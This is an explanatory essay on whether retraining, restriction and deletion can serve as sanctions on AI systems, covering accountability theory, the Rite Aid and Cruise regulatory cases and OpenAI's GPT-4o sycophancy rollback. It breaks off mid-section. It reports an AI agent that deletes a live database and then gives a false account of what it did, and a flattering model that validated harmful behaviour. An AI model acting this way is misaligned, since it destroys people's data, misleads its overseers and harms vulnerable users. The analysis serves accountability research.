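# Sanctions aimed at AI systems themselves: retraining, restriction and deletion as forms of accountability

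## What counts as a sanction, and what can be done to an AI system

When an AI system does harm, the people in charge of it can retrain it to behave differently, take away some of its tools, suspend it or delete it. Regulators have ordered such measures, AI companies have taken them on their own initiative, and some legal scholars want courts to go further and convict AI systems themselves. Some people regard these measures as sanctions, which any society that gives machines real work will need. Others regard them as repairs and precautions that burden people and mean nothing to the machine.

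Suppose a firm uses an AI agent (a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks by itself) to tidy its customers' databases. The agent is instructed to clear out old test records but deletes a customer's live database instead. The company that trained the model can retrain it to check with a person before erasing anything, remove the agent's permission to delete databases while still letting it read them, or switch the agent off. It is unclear which of these measures, if any, are sanctions. They somewhat resemble both repairing a lift, which is not a sanction, and suspending a careless technician, which is a sanction even if the employer only wants to keep the databases safe.

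An *internal sanction* is a measure that someone applies to an AI system itself because of what it did. An *external sanction* is a penalty, such as a fine, damages award or ban, that falls on a person or organisation answerable for the system, usually its developer (the organisation that trained the model) or its deployer (the organisation that put it to use). Using the term "internal sanction" for retraining or deletion does not imply that these measures serve the same purposes as sanctions among people, which is disputed.

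### Being held to account

Most writing on AI accountability borrows its definition from a study of European government. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor, superior or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens defines the actor as an individual or an organisation. He had officials and public agencies in mind and does not discuss software.

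The definition is deliberately narrow. It excludes publishing information, because nobody in particular has to examine it, and consulting the public, because consultation comes before a decision and accountability comes after. Bovens argued that control is broader than accountability, since it includes orders, financial incentives and anything else that gives one party power over another, whether or not anybody has to explain anything. If the developer in the deleted database case spots the deletion in a log and ships a corrected model overnight, it has controlled the agent effectively, but nobody has been called to account.

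Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires sanctions. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough, but Bovens argued that the possibility of a sanction, even one the forum never imposes, separates being held to account from merely providing information. He still used "consequences" in his definition because "sanction" sounds legal and negative. An ombudsman often gets people redress without any power to penalise, and a forum can also reward. His examples of consequences include fines, disciplinary measures, a minister's resignation, damaging publicity, and a forum's use of its power to block or amend the actor's decisions. The last is quite similar to cutting an AI agent's permissions. But an official or agency would normally prefer to avoid each of these consequences, and it is far from obvious that an AI agent has any preferences about its permissions.

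The political scientist Staffan Lindberg disliked this redefinition and complained that people misread "sanction" when they take it to mean only punishment. He also differed on what the forum sanctions, which in his account is an actor's failure to justify its decisions. On this view, an agent that deleted the database and then gave a false report of what it had done could be sanctioned, but an agent that gave a full and satisfactory explanation could not, however large the loss.

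Schillemans (2013), in *The Public Accountability Review*, a survey of research in six disciplines, divided the accountability process into three phases. In the information phase, the actor reports on its conduct. In the debating phase, the forum assesses the report, asks for more information, and hears the actor's defence. In the sanctions or judgment phase, the forum reaches a conclusion and decides whether and how to sanction. Today's language models can take part in the first two phases to a limited extent. The firm can ask the agent why it took a live database for a test one, and the agent will produce an answer, though the answer may not report the real cause. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, avoid this problem by treating the AI system as a "proxy actor". They read its stated reasons as an account that people can audit, and they expressly claim neither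 legal personhood nor moral guilt for it. This method is workable for the first two phases, but it does not make the AI system a target for sanctions, because a proxy stands in for someone else.

### Sanctions among other remedies

A forum that finds fault can do more than impose sanctions. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask what software agents would need to take part in accountability, both giving accounts and demanding them from one another. They borrow four remedies from work on children's rights. Redress puts the failure right, compensation pays for the harm, a guarantee of non-repetition changes rules, training or monitoring so that the failure does not recur, and a sanction is imposed on the party responsible. For the deleted database, redress means restoring it from a backup, and compensation means paying for the lost business. Retraining the model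 and cutting the agent's permissions both look like guarantees of non-repetition.

A guarantee of non-repetition, unlike a sanction, does not depend on anyone being at fault. Cranefield and Oren describe a contractor who followed every safety regulation and still had an accident. A tribunal may find that the contractor has no case to answer and still recommend additional safety procedures. Correction, meaning a change that keeps a fault from recurring, can therefore be all that a proper response requires. This is the simplest reason to doubt that retraining is a sanction, since a developer would retrain a model even if its error were purely an accident of bad data.

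Their worked example supports the same conclusion. Robots and drones from several countries are helping after an earthquake, under a human operator. A supply robot makes way for a rescue robot, runs into an obstacle missing from its map, and arrives hours late, after the condition of the wounded has worsened. The operator questions both robots and learns that the supply robot did not request a new aerial survey because its rules allowed one only if its map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the threshold to one hour, tells the mapping drones to fly more often, and sends a delivery drone with the supplies. Later a drone crashes because its battery check did not account for the cold, and the operator sends every drone a better battery model. The example includes a forum, an account, a debate and a judgement, followed by redress and several corrections.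 No robot is penalised, and it is hard to see what a penalty would have added.

Elsewhere in the paper, Cranefield and Oren reason that a rational agent will put more effort into the goals it is accountable for, to avoid being sanctioned if it fails. This claim applies to agents that weigh a future penalty when they choose, and the earthquake story does not test it.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, writes, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." He complains that people today cannot question an AI system or enter into a discussion with it, "let alone sanction it", but he does not say what sanctioning one would involve. In his account of accountable AI, the forum questions "a responsible party", and in his examples developers, policymakers and AI companies have to answer. In the process he describes, someone delegates a task to an AI agent, a forum asks for an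 explanation, a response and a discussion follow, and the forum judges and sanctions. He then adds "updates to AI agent" as a separate step from the sanction, though he concedes that the two may sometimes coincide. In his view, sanctions are tools for steering actors towards good conduct, and the updated system is the intended result.

Kun's cases fit that division. The UK's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data, which penalized the company, not its software. Auditors examined pymetrics, a firm whose software screened job applicants, and agreed to give it 30 days to address any negative findings before they published them; publication was the only sanction available. The Houston school district's case comes closest to an internal sanction. The district rated teachers with a proprietary algorithm that neither they nor the district could inspect,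 and used the ratings in decisions about pay and dismissal. The teachers won in court about a decade after the algorithm was introduced, and the district stopped using it, but the ruling was a defeat for the district rather than a sanction on the algorithm. Kun supports external sanctions that lead to corrections. He leaves internal sanctions open as a possibility but gives no example of one.

### Punishment, and what it is for

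Punishment is the most demanding kind of sanction, and the proposals to convict AI systems depend on it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic list of its conditions, which Thomsen (2022), in *What is punishment?*, takes apart one by one. In Hart's standard case:

- the measure involves pain or other consequences that people normally consider unpleasant;
- it answers an offence against legal rules;
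- it falls on the actual or supposed offender, for that offence;
- human beings other than the offender impose it intentionally;
- those who impose it act as an authority under the legal system whose rules the offence broke.

Switching off the database agent meets some of these conditions more easily than others. The developer is not a legal authority and the agent broke no law addressed to it, but a court could act as the authority and a statute could set rules for AI agents. It is harder to show that the consequence is unpleasant. Thomsen points out that a definition has to settle whether the punished party must actually suffer or whether it is enough, as Hart suggests, that people ordinarily consider the consequence unpleasant. If ordinary opinion decides, deletion might qualify, because it resembles death. If the punished party must actually be worse off, the answer depends on whether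 an AI system has interests that can be harmed, and nobody has established that it does.

Jeremy Bentham, in *The Rationale of Punishment*, defined punishment as an evil that befalls someone because another person directly intends it, in response to an apparent act or omission. A developer that retrains a model intends to improve it. If the model loses anything, the loss is a by-product, as it is when a hospital confines a patient with an infectious disease. On Bentham's definition, retraining for this purpose is not punishment, even if the model suffers from it.

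Hart's definition of punishment requires the punisher to be human, but not the offender. Thomsen finds even that requirement strange, since it would mean the Vulcans of *Star Trek* could not punish anybody. In a chapter on the definition, Nicolas Nayfeld widens Hart's account to cover aversive consequences imposed on any "being" for something in the past that it is charged with. So neither definition rules out punishing an AI system. Hart also warned against settling moral questions by definition, and whether deletion does what punishment does, or is useful at all, does not depend on whether we call it punishment.

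The usual aims of punishment are a better test.

*Retribution* imposes a penalty because the wrongdoer deserves it, which presupposes that the wrongdoer could have understood and done otherwise. *Deterrence* prevents wrongs by making the actor, or others like it, expect a penalty. *Incapacitation* takes away the means to do wrong, as prison does while it lasts, and it works even on people who cannot reason about penalties. *Rehabilitation* changes offenders so that they no longer want to offend. *Public condemnation* declares that the act was wrong. Some philosophers count this declaration as part of punishment itself, and Thomsen adds it to Hart's list as a possible sixth condition.

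Incapacitation and rehabilitation apply easily to AI systems, since a system's permissions can be removed and its model can be changed. Condemnation requires an audience, which can be human. Retribution and deterrence depend on the capacities of the system itself. Retribution requires that it be capable of deserving punishment, while deterrence requires only that it respond to the consequences it expects.

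Hart also separated the purpose of punishment from the question of who may fairly be punished. On the second question, *Hart's Combined Theory*, a set of university course notes on his 1959 essay, reports his view that society may fairly enforce its laws only if people have the opportunity to avoid punishment, and so only against voluntary acts by the mentally competent. Hart meant this to protect people. For a machine, it raises the practical question of whether the agent could have taken the penalty into account. If it could not, it had no opportunity to avoid the penalty, and the penalty could not have deterred it.

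### What there is to act on

"The AI" that deleted the database can refer to several things. The *weights* are the numbers, often many billions, that training sets and that determine how a model responds to its input. The *model* is the trained set of weights, which a company can store and copy like any other file. An *instance* is one running copy of the model. An *agent* is a copy, or a group of copies, with tools and a task. While one instance deletes the database, thousands of others running on the same weights may be drafting letters or writing code for other customers.

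These measures act on different parts of an AI system. Ending the instance stops one run, which would have ended anyway when the task was over. *Restriction* removes tools, permissions, users or running time from the agent but leaves the weights unchanged. *Retraining* alters the weights, which changes the behavior of every future instance of the new version, including those that serve customers who never had a complaint. *Deletion* in the full sense destroys the weights or permanently withdraws the model from use. In ordinary speech, "switching it off" can mean ending the run, suspending the agent or deleting the model, which differ greatly in their consequences and in whether anyone can reverse them.

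An AI system's behaviour depends on its instructions as well as its weights. Nguyen and colleagues gave three openly available models extra training on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, using either the rules as people had written them or inverted versions. When given dilemmas about secrets and favouritism, the models trained on the inverted rules gave fewer reasons based on safety and more based on self-interest. But a system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer places before a conversation, could suppress this pattern or bring it out, and a bad prompt could also override the safe behaviour of models without the extra training. The fault behind a deleted database might equally lie in the weights, the instructions, the permissions or a mixture of them, so an investigator who blames "the model" may be blaming the wrong part.

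### Three ways to change conduct

A measure can change what an AI system does by altering its weights, taking away its means of acting, or giving it the prospect of a consequence that it considers when deciding what to do. Bentham called the human counterparts amendment, disablement and determent.

Training can alter a model's weights, making some responses more likely and others less likely, without the model foreseeing the change or knowing about it. The score a developer gives a response is an input to the procedure that adjusts the weights, and it would work the same way on a system with no notion of penalties, although people often say that a low score "punishes" the model. Restricting what a system can do requires even less of it, because an agent without permission to delete cannot delete, whatever it expects or wants.

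The prospect of a penalty works only if the system anticipates it. In its simplest form the condition for deterrence is that an actor refrains from a wrong when

gain < chance of the penalty × size of the penalty.

Suppose an AI agent can finish sooner by skipping a backup, and finishing sooner is worth 10 points on whatever scale it uses to rank its options. If detected, skipping the backup carries a penalty of 40 points, and the agent puts the chance of detection at 20 per cent. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 40 = 8 points, which is less than 10, so the agent skips the backup. If better monitoring raises the chance to 30 per cent, the expected penalty becomes 12 points and the agent makes the backup. Raising the penalty to 60 points without changing the monitoring has the same effect.

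Most of the difficulty lies in what the arithmetic assumes. The chance and size of the penalty are those the agent believes in, so a penalty it has never heard of has no effect. The penalty also has to affect how the agent ranks its options. If deletion has a value of zero to the agent, the right-hand side is zero at any level of detection, which is one reason for the claim that nobody can sanction an AI at all. The condition does not require the agent to feel pain. A program that cares about nothing, in the ordinary sense of caring, would satisfy it as long as the threatened loss lowered the score of the forbidden option. Someone can therefore doubt that machines suffer and still think that threats might work on them, and experiments can test whether they do.

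The prospect of a penalty can also have effects that the penalty itself does not. Bovens observed that many actors anticipate a forum's disapproval and adjust their policies before the forum responds. Deleting the database agent's model afterwards cannot change that model's behaviour, because it no longer runs. The deletion can deter only if that model expected it beforehand, or if other models learn of it and take it as a warning.

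### Four questions for any measure

A measure against an AI system may change its weights, its permissions, its instructions, a single run, or only the public record. An order to "remove" a system can leave its weights on a server, where they can be redeployed under another name.

Retraining uses the developer's money and computing time. Restriction deprives users of a service they may have relied on, and deletion can waste everything the developer spent on training. If these losses fall entirely on people and organisations, the measure may still discipline them, but as an external sanction.

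The prospect of a measure could alter the conduct of the AI system, the company behind it, or both, so its effect on each has to be assessed separately. A developer that fears an order to delete its model has a strong reason to test it more carefully, even if the prospect of deletion does not change how the model behaves.

Measures differ in whom they satisfy. The owner of the lost database may want the money back, an explanation, an assurance that it will not happen to anyone else, or the removal of the system that caused the loss. Restoring the data and paying compensation would meet the wish for money but not the wish for removal.

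## Regulators' orders against a faulty system: Rite Aid's face recognition and Cruise's driverless cars

In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, settled a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid on terms that included destroying part of a face recognition system. Two months earlier, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had barred Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, from running driverless cars on the state's roads. Both agencies acted after a machine's errors had hurt people, and both had legal power only over the company operating it.

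### Rite Aid's watchlist

From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of earlier theft or other trouble. According to the FTC, employees filled a watchlist with tens of thousands of pictures, often screenshots from security cameras or photos from their own phones. Their instructions were to "push for as many enrollments as possible". When a customer's face seemed to match a picture, the system sent an alert to an employee's phone. For most entries, employees had standing instructions to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

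Many of the matches were implausible. In one five-day period, a single picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops between New York and Seattle. A picture that staff in the Bronx uploaded in May 2020 produced more than 1,000 alerts over the next few months, 99 per cent of them around Los Angeles. The FTC alleged thousands of false matches and said they were more likely in shops in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. CBS News, citing the complaint, reported that an employee had stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Rite Aid had never asked its first supplier whether anyone had tested the software for accuracy, and the supplier had expressly disclaimed responsibility for misidentifications.

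Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying these allegations. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*, the company said it "fundamentally" disagreed with them. It described the system as a pilot in a limited number of shops and said it had ended the pilot more than three years earlier.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which a federal judge signed on 23 February 2024, bars Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security or surveillance in its shops or on its retail websites. The company had 45 days to destroy the photos and videos it had collected for the system, along with "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom", and to confirm under penalty of perjury that it had done so. It had 60 days to identify every outside firm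 that had received this material, instruct each one to delete it and ask for written confirmation.

Other duties apply to any biometric surveillance Rite Aid runs in future. It must test a system before use and every year afterwards, under realistic conditions, and measure whether error rates differ by race, sex, age or disability. At least once a month it must review the watchlist and remove any picture that has produced two or more false matches. Under that rule, the Bronx picture, which set off alerts for months, would have been due for removal at the next monthly review. If the company cannot promptly eliminate a serious risk to customers, it must switch the system off.

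The monthly review deals with the fault more directly than deletion does. Judging by the complaint, the trouble lay largely in blurry pictures, missing tests and employees who acted on alerts they had no reason to trust. The deletion clause, however, depends on where a model's training data came from. A supplier could keep inaccurate matching software if it had trained it on photographs from elsewhere, while a model derived from Rite Aid's pictures had to be deleted even if it worked well. The FTC first wrote the clause for companies that had wrongly obtained or kept data. Rite Aid had already shelved the system, so deletion could not stop a harm in progress, though it did prevent the company from reviving the system.

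### How deletion became a remedy

The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users after telling them it collected nothing that could identify them. It used the data to train algorithms that targeted advertisements. In November 2019 the FTC ordered it to delete the data and any algorithms that originated from it "in whole or in part". *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), a law review article, identifies this as the first order of its kind. The FTC included nearly the same wording in a 2021 order against Everalbum, a photo storage app that had trained face recognition on its users' pictures and had kept pictures after people closed their accounts. It did so again in a 2022 order against the company formerly called Weight Watchers, whose weight-loss app had unlawfully gathered information about children.

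A company that has to delete only its training data keeps the model it built with that data, and the model can still do harm. Researchers have extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages of training text from ChatGPT, and a model can also be used to infer a stranger's health or religion from patterns in other people's records. A large enough fine might deter companies just as well, but regulators struggle to set the amount, and a company that has paid has every reason to keep using the model. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, made this complaint in 2019, when Google paid a fine over children's data on YouTube and kept the algorithm that the data had improved. His colleague Rebecca Slaughter later used the words "Not worth it" to sum up the message of the deletion orders to companies.

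The FTC has not always asked for deletion. When it charged Amazon in 2023 with unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa devices, it barred the company from training on such recordings in future but let it keep the models it already had. When Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had ruled on the remedy and no statute had defined it. The FTC's orders came mostly from settlements, in which the company gives up the chance to argue its case. Private litigants have started to ask for deletion too. The New York Times, for example, wants a court to order the destruction of the OpenAI models that incorporate its articles.

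Most of these orders are not internal sanctions, because they do not respond to anything the model did. Cambridge Analytica's targeting algorithms, for example, may have worked exactly as intended. Rite Aid's case comes closer, since the complaint centred on false matches, but even there the clause applies to models based on where they came from, regardless of how they behaved.

### The cost of the model

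Wilf-Townsend thinks deletion is useful but the FTC's formula for it is badly drawn. He calls the formula a "no bad bytes" rule because it requires a model to be deleted if any fraction of its training data was unlawful. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.2 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes), or roughly 0.000009 per cent of the 13 trillion on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If training on Shakespeare, or even on a single 500-word blog post, turned out to be unlawful, the formula would require OpenAI to destroy the whole model, even though the text contributed almost nothing to its ability to translate or write software.

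FTC officials have called the remedy "algorithmic disgorgement", after disgorgement, an old rule that makes wrongdoers hand over their profits. Courts limit disgorgement to the profit from the wrongdoing, but the deletion formula has no such limit.

Suppose two firms each train a model partly on medical records they had no right to use, and each does patients 2 million dollars' worth of harm. One model cost 1 million dollars to build and the other 100 million. The larger figure is realistic, since Wilf-Townsend cites estimates of about 78 million for GPT-4 and about 191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. If regulators catch one such case in four, the penalty must be 8 million dollars for the expected penalty to equal the harm (0.25 × 8 million = 2 million). Deletion gives the first firm an expected loss of only 250,000 dollars, so it has little reason to prevent the harm. The second firm's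 expected loss is 25 million dollars, so it has reason to spend up to that much to prevent 2 million dollars of harm, or not to build the model at all.

Disgorgement would reverse the ranking if the records accounted for a much larger share of the cheap model's value than of the expensive model's. Suppose each model is worth what it cost, and the records account for 90 per cent of the cheap model's value and 0.1 per cent of the expensive model's. The first firm would then owe 900,000 dollars and the second 100,000.

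Wilf-Townsend wants courts to begin by roughly estimating how much of a model's value came from unlawful data. If most of it did, he would generally allow deletion. Otherwise, he would have the court ask whether the firm knew what it was doing, how much harm the model will go on causing, who else depends on it, and whether a milder remedy would work. He compares the innocent firm to a landowner who builds slightly over a neighbour's boundary by honest mistake. If the intrusion is small and removing it would be expensive, courts usually let the building stand and make the owner pay. They would probably be less lenient with a firm that has repeatedly ignored the law.

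Supporters of deletion reply that large technology companies treat fines as a cost of doing business, and that the situation calls for a frightening penalty. Wilf-Townsend agrees that a penalty should exceed the harm when many offenders escape, as in the example above, but thinks it should still have a limit. He is most persuasive on private lawsuits, where someone with a trivial claim could threaten a company's main asset and demand a large settlement. His argument is weaker against the FTC's record so far, and he concedes that the agency has plausibly used the remedy proportionately.

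His objection also bears on who is being sanctioned. In the example, both models have their weights erased. If deletion were a death penalty for machines, as some proposals for convicting AI systems describe it, both would have received the same sentence for the same harm. Only the owners' losses differ, by 99 million dollars, and calling that difference unfair treats the owner as the one being sanctioned.

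### Removing the data's influence and keeping the model

*Machine unlearning* may be a cheaper way to undo unlawful training than retraining a model from scratch. It alters the model's weights so that the model behaves as though it had never been trained on certain data. Wilf-Townsend includes it among the milder measures a court should consider, along with additional training and filters that block certain outputs. But he also cites a 2024 evaluation that found unlearning methods generally failed to stop private information leaking out and could make the model worse at other things.

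Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a developer would remain liable even if unlearning made its model's outputs statistically identical, for every input, to those of a model retrained without the disputed data. In their view, the infringement was complete when the developer saved the unlicensed book to its server. They compare this to theft, where a thief who returns the goods may get a lighter punishment but has still committed the crime. They add that the weights themselves may count as an unlawful copy for as long as someone could recover the text from them. This second argument works better against filters, which leave the weights unchanged, than against unlearning that removes the text. Their whole case also assumes that training on copyrighted work without permission is infringement, whereas much of the legal scholarship they survey regards such training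 as fair use.

Their first argument, that changing a model now cannot make an earlier unlawful act lawful, seems right. But whether a company has complied with a deletion order is a narrower question, and the answer depends on the order's wording. Unlearning would not have satisfied the Rite Aid order, because a model that retains no trace of the photographs was still derived from them. The FTC's 2023 order against Ring, a maker of home security cameras, required deletion "unless such deletion is technically infeasible", but that exception does not make unlearning an acceptable substitute.

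If the main worry is that a model will reveal a patient's records, a court could instead let the developer keep the model on condition that independent testers try to extract the records and fail. Unlearning could then count as compliance, though a developer might find the test hard to pass with present methods. The patient could still claim damages for what had already happened.

### Cruise's permits

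Cruise's trouble began at about 9.30 in the evening on 2 October 2023, near Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), an unidentified vehicle struck a pedestrian in a crosswalk and knocked the person into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour before it stopped again.

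Cruise's representatives met DMV and highway patrol officials the next day and showed them video from the car's cameras. According to the DMV, the video ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits with immediate effect.

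The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds. Two concern the driving: the vehicles were not safe for public operation, and the danger was serious enough to require immediate suspension. The other two are that the company had misrepresented safety information and that, by an act or omission, it had made its testing an unreasonable risk. Staffan Lindberg, who holds that a forum sanctions an actor's failure to justify its decisions, would recognise only the second pair as grounds for a sanction. In his view, the company's silence called for a penalty, while the car's manoeuvre called for a repair, but the DMV dealt with both through one suspension.

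The suspension covered both Cruise's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, and it had no end date. Cruise could apply to have the permits back once it had shown that it had corrected the deficiencies. It kept a third permit, for testing with a human safety driver. The same software could therefore stay on the road as long as someone was there to override it, so the suspension was an ordinary preventive restriction.

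Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states two days later, and in November 2023, about two weeks after the suspension, it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It told the federal road safety regulator that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was designed to pull over. The new version would keep the car where it was after a crash of this kind. Cruise went back to driving with people at the wheel, but General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, before driverless rides for the public had resumed.

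### One driver in every car

The car that dragged the pedestrian was operating under Cruise's deployment permit. The DMV suspended the testing permit as well, because the car's behaviour raised concerns that the test vehicles "also lack the ability" to respond safely. The inference is sound for software, since every car on the same version would probably have done the same thing in the same place. If a taxi driver drags a pedestrian, by contrast, the authorities suspend only that driver's licence, unless other drivers at the firm have also done something wrong.

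In December 2023, two cars belonging to Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, hit the same pickup truck minutes apart in Phoenix. Another vehicle was towing the truck at an odd angle. A human driver who had seen the first crash would have given the truck more room. Waymo recalled the software in 444 cars and fixed all of them with the same correction.

Ordinary traffic penalties work badly for such a driver. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 averaged one minor offence every five years, which would be a good record for a human motorist, the fleet would accumulate 200 offences a year. A law that treated the software as a single driver and withdrew its licence after four offences would ground the fleet in about a week. If the law instead treated each car as a separate driver, a dangerous habit shared by all of them might go unpunished for years, because no single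 car would accumulate enough offences. A regulator has to look at the rate of offences per mile and whether they have a common cause, as it would for a defective brake.

In September 2025, police looking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn. They pulled it over but could not issue a ticket, because nobody was inside and California ticketed only human drivers for traffic violations. They reported the fault to the company and let the car go.

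The state had already passed a law to close this gap, AB 1777, which took effect in July 2026. A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can now issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. The notice carries no fine, but the manufacturer must pass it on to the DMV. This puts the offence on record with the agency that can restrict or suspend the manufacturer's permits, and alerts the engineers who can correct the fault in every car.

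### Who paid, and who was satisfied

Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy when it signed the settlement. The terms the FTC announced did not include a fine, and the court's order expressly allowed the company to distribute its assets to creditors. The models Rite Aid had to delete came from a system it had already abandoned, so the ban and the monitoring duties were the heavier burden. The Cruise suspension led to far greater losses, although it did not require the company to delete anything. General Motors lost a business, passengers lost a service, and many employees lost their jobs.

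The threat of these measures could influence the companies but not the systems themselves. A face-matching program compares images and doesn't take the prospect of an FTC order into account, and nothing in the DMV's order suggests that the risk of losing a permit affected how Cruise's cars drove. After describing the Rite Aid case, the FTC advised other firms considering surveillance technology to "take note", and any company running driverless cars could see what had happened to Cruise. Such a threat makes a firm more careful, but it can also make the firm slower to admit a mistake, which is a good reason to treat concealment as a separate ground for suspension, as the DMV did.

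Both orders pleased people who had wanted the technology curbed. EPIC, a campaign group, approved of the notice, outside assessments and deletion that the FTC required in *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning*. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) applauded the suspension and urged a second state agency to reverse its approval of more driverless cars.

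The settlement did less for the customers whom Rite Aid's staff had wrongly accused. In the comments under the FTC's post about the case, one reader asked to join a class action, and another described two years in court over a false accusation of shoplifting at Rite Aid. Nobody has checked these stories, but if they are true, the settlement gave these customers no money and no admission that the company had wronged them.

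## Retraining after a fault: the GPT-4o flattery update

AI companies also correct their models without an order from a regulator. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Within days the company replaced it with an earlier version. It explained why in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

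### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI trains models like GPT-4o in stages. It starts with a base model that has learned from a large body of text, trains it on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores are based on what OpenAI calls reward signals, which measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for its models, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

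The April update added a signal to this mixture, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably made the flattery worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations added to the effect. In its first post, OpenAI described the mistake more simply, as too much attention to short-term feedback.

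Changing the weight given to each signal can reverse what a model learns. In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users give the honest answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If each signal counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6, and training then pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no such figures, so outsiders cannot check how much each change contributed.

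Besides flattering users, the model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions, according to OpenAI. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter report on the episode, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about going hungry and received them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

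The update had mostly done well in OpenAI's own tests, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured flattery. OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

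The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o without changing its weights, since a rollback only swaps one set of weights for another. The changed system prompt was the only measure that acted on that version while it was running, and it altered the model's instructions rather than its weights. Retraining was mainly the cause of the fault, because the update was itself a round of further training. OpenAI also promised to refine its training to steer later versions away from flattery, which is what people usually mean by retraining a model after a fault.

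The fault came from the rewards the developer had chosen. If flattering answers score well, training makes them more common, whether or not anything in the model seeks approval. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which an AI model single-mindedly pursues human approval, for instance by tailoring its answers to the quirks of the people who rate them. This fits the outcome but suggests a scheme on the model's part, which the facts do not require. OpenAI accepted that interpreting user feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". In Bovens's terms, the company was the actor, and its users and the public were the forum. The company explained what it had done, and nobody needed an explanation from GPT-4o. People criticised the company, and it suffered some embarrassment.

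The rollback satisfied users who wanted the flattery to stop. OpenAI lost some engineering time and had to withdraw a release, and users who had liked the new version lost it. OpenAI offered nothing in either post to people who had acted on the model's bad advice.

### What a negative reward does

The arithmetic behind a low score is easy to follow when a model can give only two answers, one bad and one good.

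The model holds a number, called a *logit*, for each answer. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. If the bad answer's logit is 0 and the good answer's is 1.386, the results before dividing are 1 and 4, so the model gives the bad answer 20 per cent of the time.

The basic method for training on rewards is the *policy gradient*. After the model has given an answer and received a reward, the procedure changes each logit as follows:

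change in logit = step size × (reward − baseline) × (1 if the model gave this answer, otherwise 0, minus the answer's probability).

The step size sets how much a single training update changes the model. The baseline is a reference level that the procedure compares the reward to.

Suppose the model gives the bad answer and receives a reward of −1, with a baseline of 0 and a step size of 0.5. The bad answer's logit changes by 0.5 × (−1) × (1 − 0.2) = −0.4. The good answer's logit changes by 0.5 × (−1) × (0 − 0.8) = +0.4. The logits are now −0.4 and 1.786, and raising e to each gives about 0.67 and 5.97. This one update therefore reduces the probability of the bad answer from 20 per cent to 0.67 ÷ 6.64, or about 10 per cent.

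The same principle applies in a real language model, where an answer is a long string of tokens and its probability depends on billions of weights. The procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the probability of the whole answer, then adjusts all the weights at once in proportion to the reward minus the baseline.

In this calculation the −1 is only a multiplier applied after the model has answered. The 10 per cent figure follows from the formula alone.

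A developer can also make the bad answer less likely without using a negative reward. Suppose it trains the model only on the good answer, with a reward of +1. The first update makes the good answer more likely, and because the two probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, the bad answer's probability falls from 20 to 17 per cent. After five such updates it is again about 10 per cent, so positive rewards alone produce the same result here, but more slowly.

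### Punished, or rewarded less

More generally, the sign of the reward means little. The table shows how the bad answer's logit changes, for the same model at 20 per cent, under three reward schemes that differ only by a constant added to the rewards for both answers.

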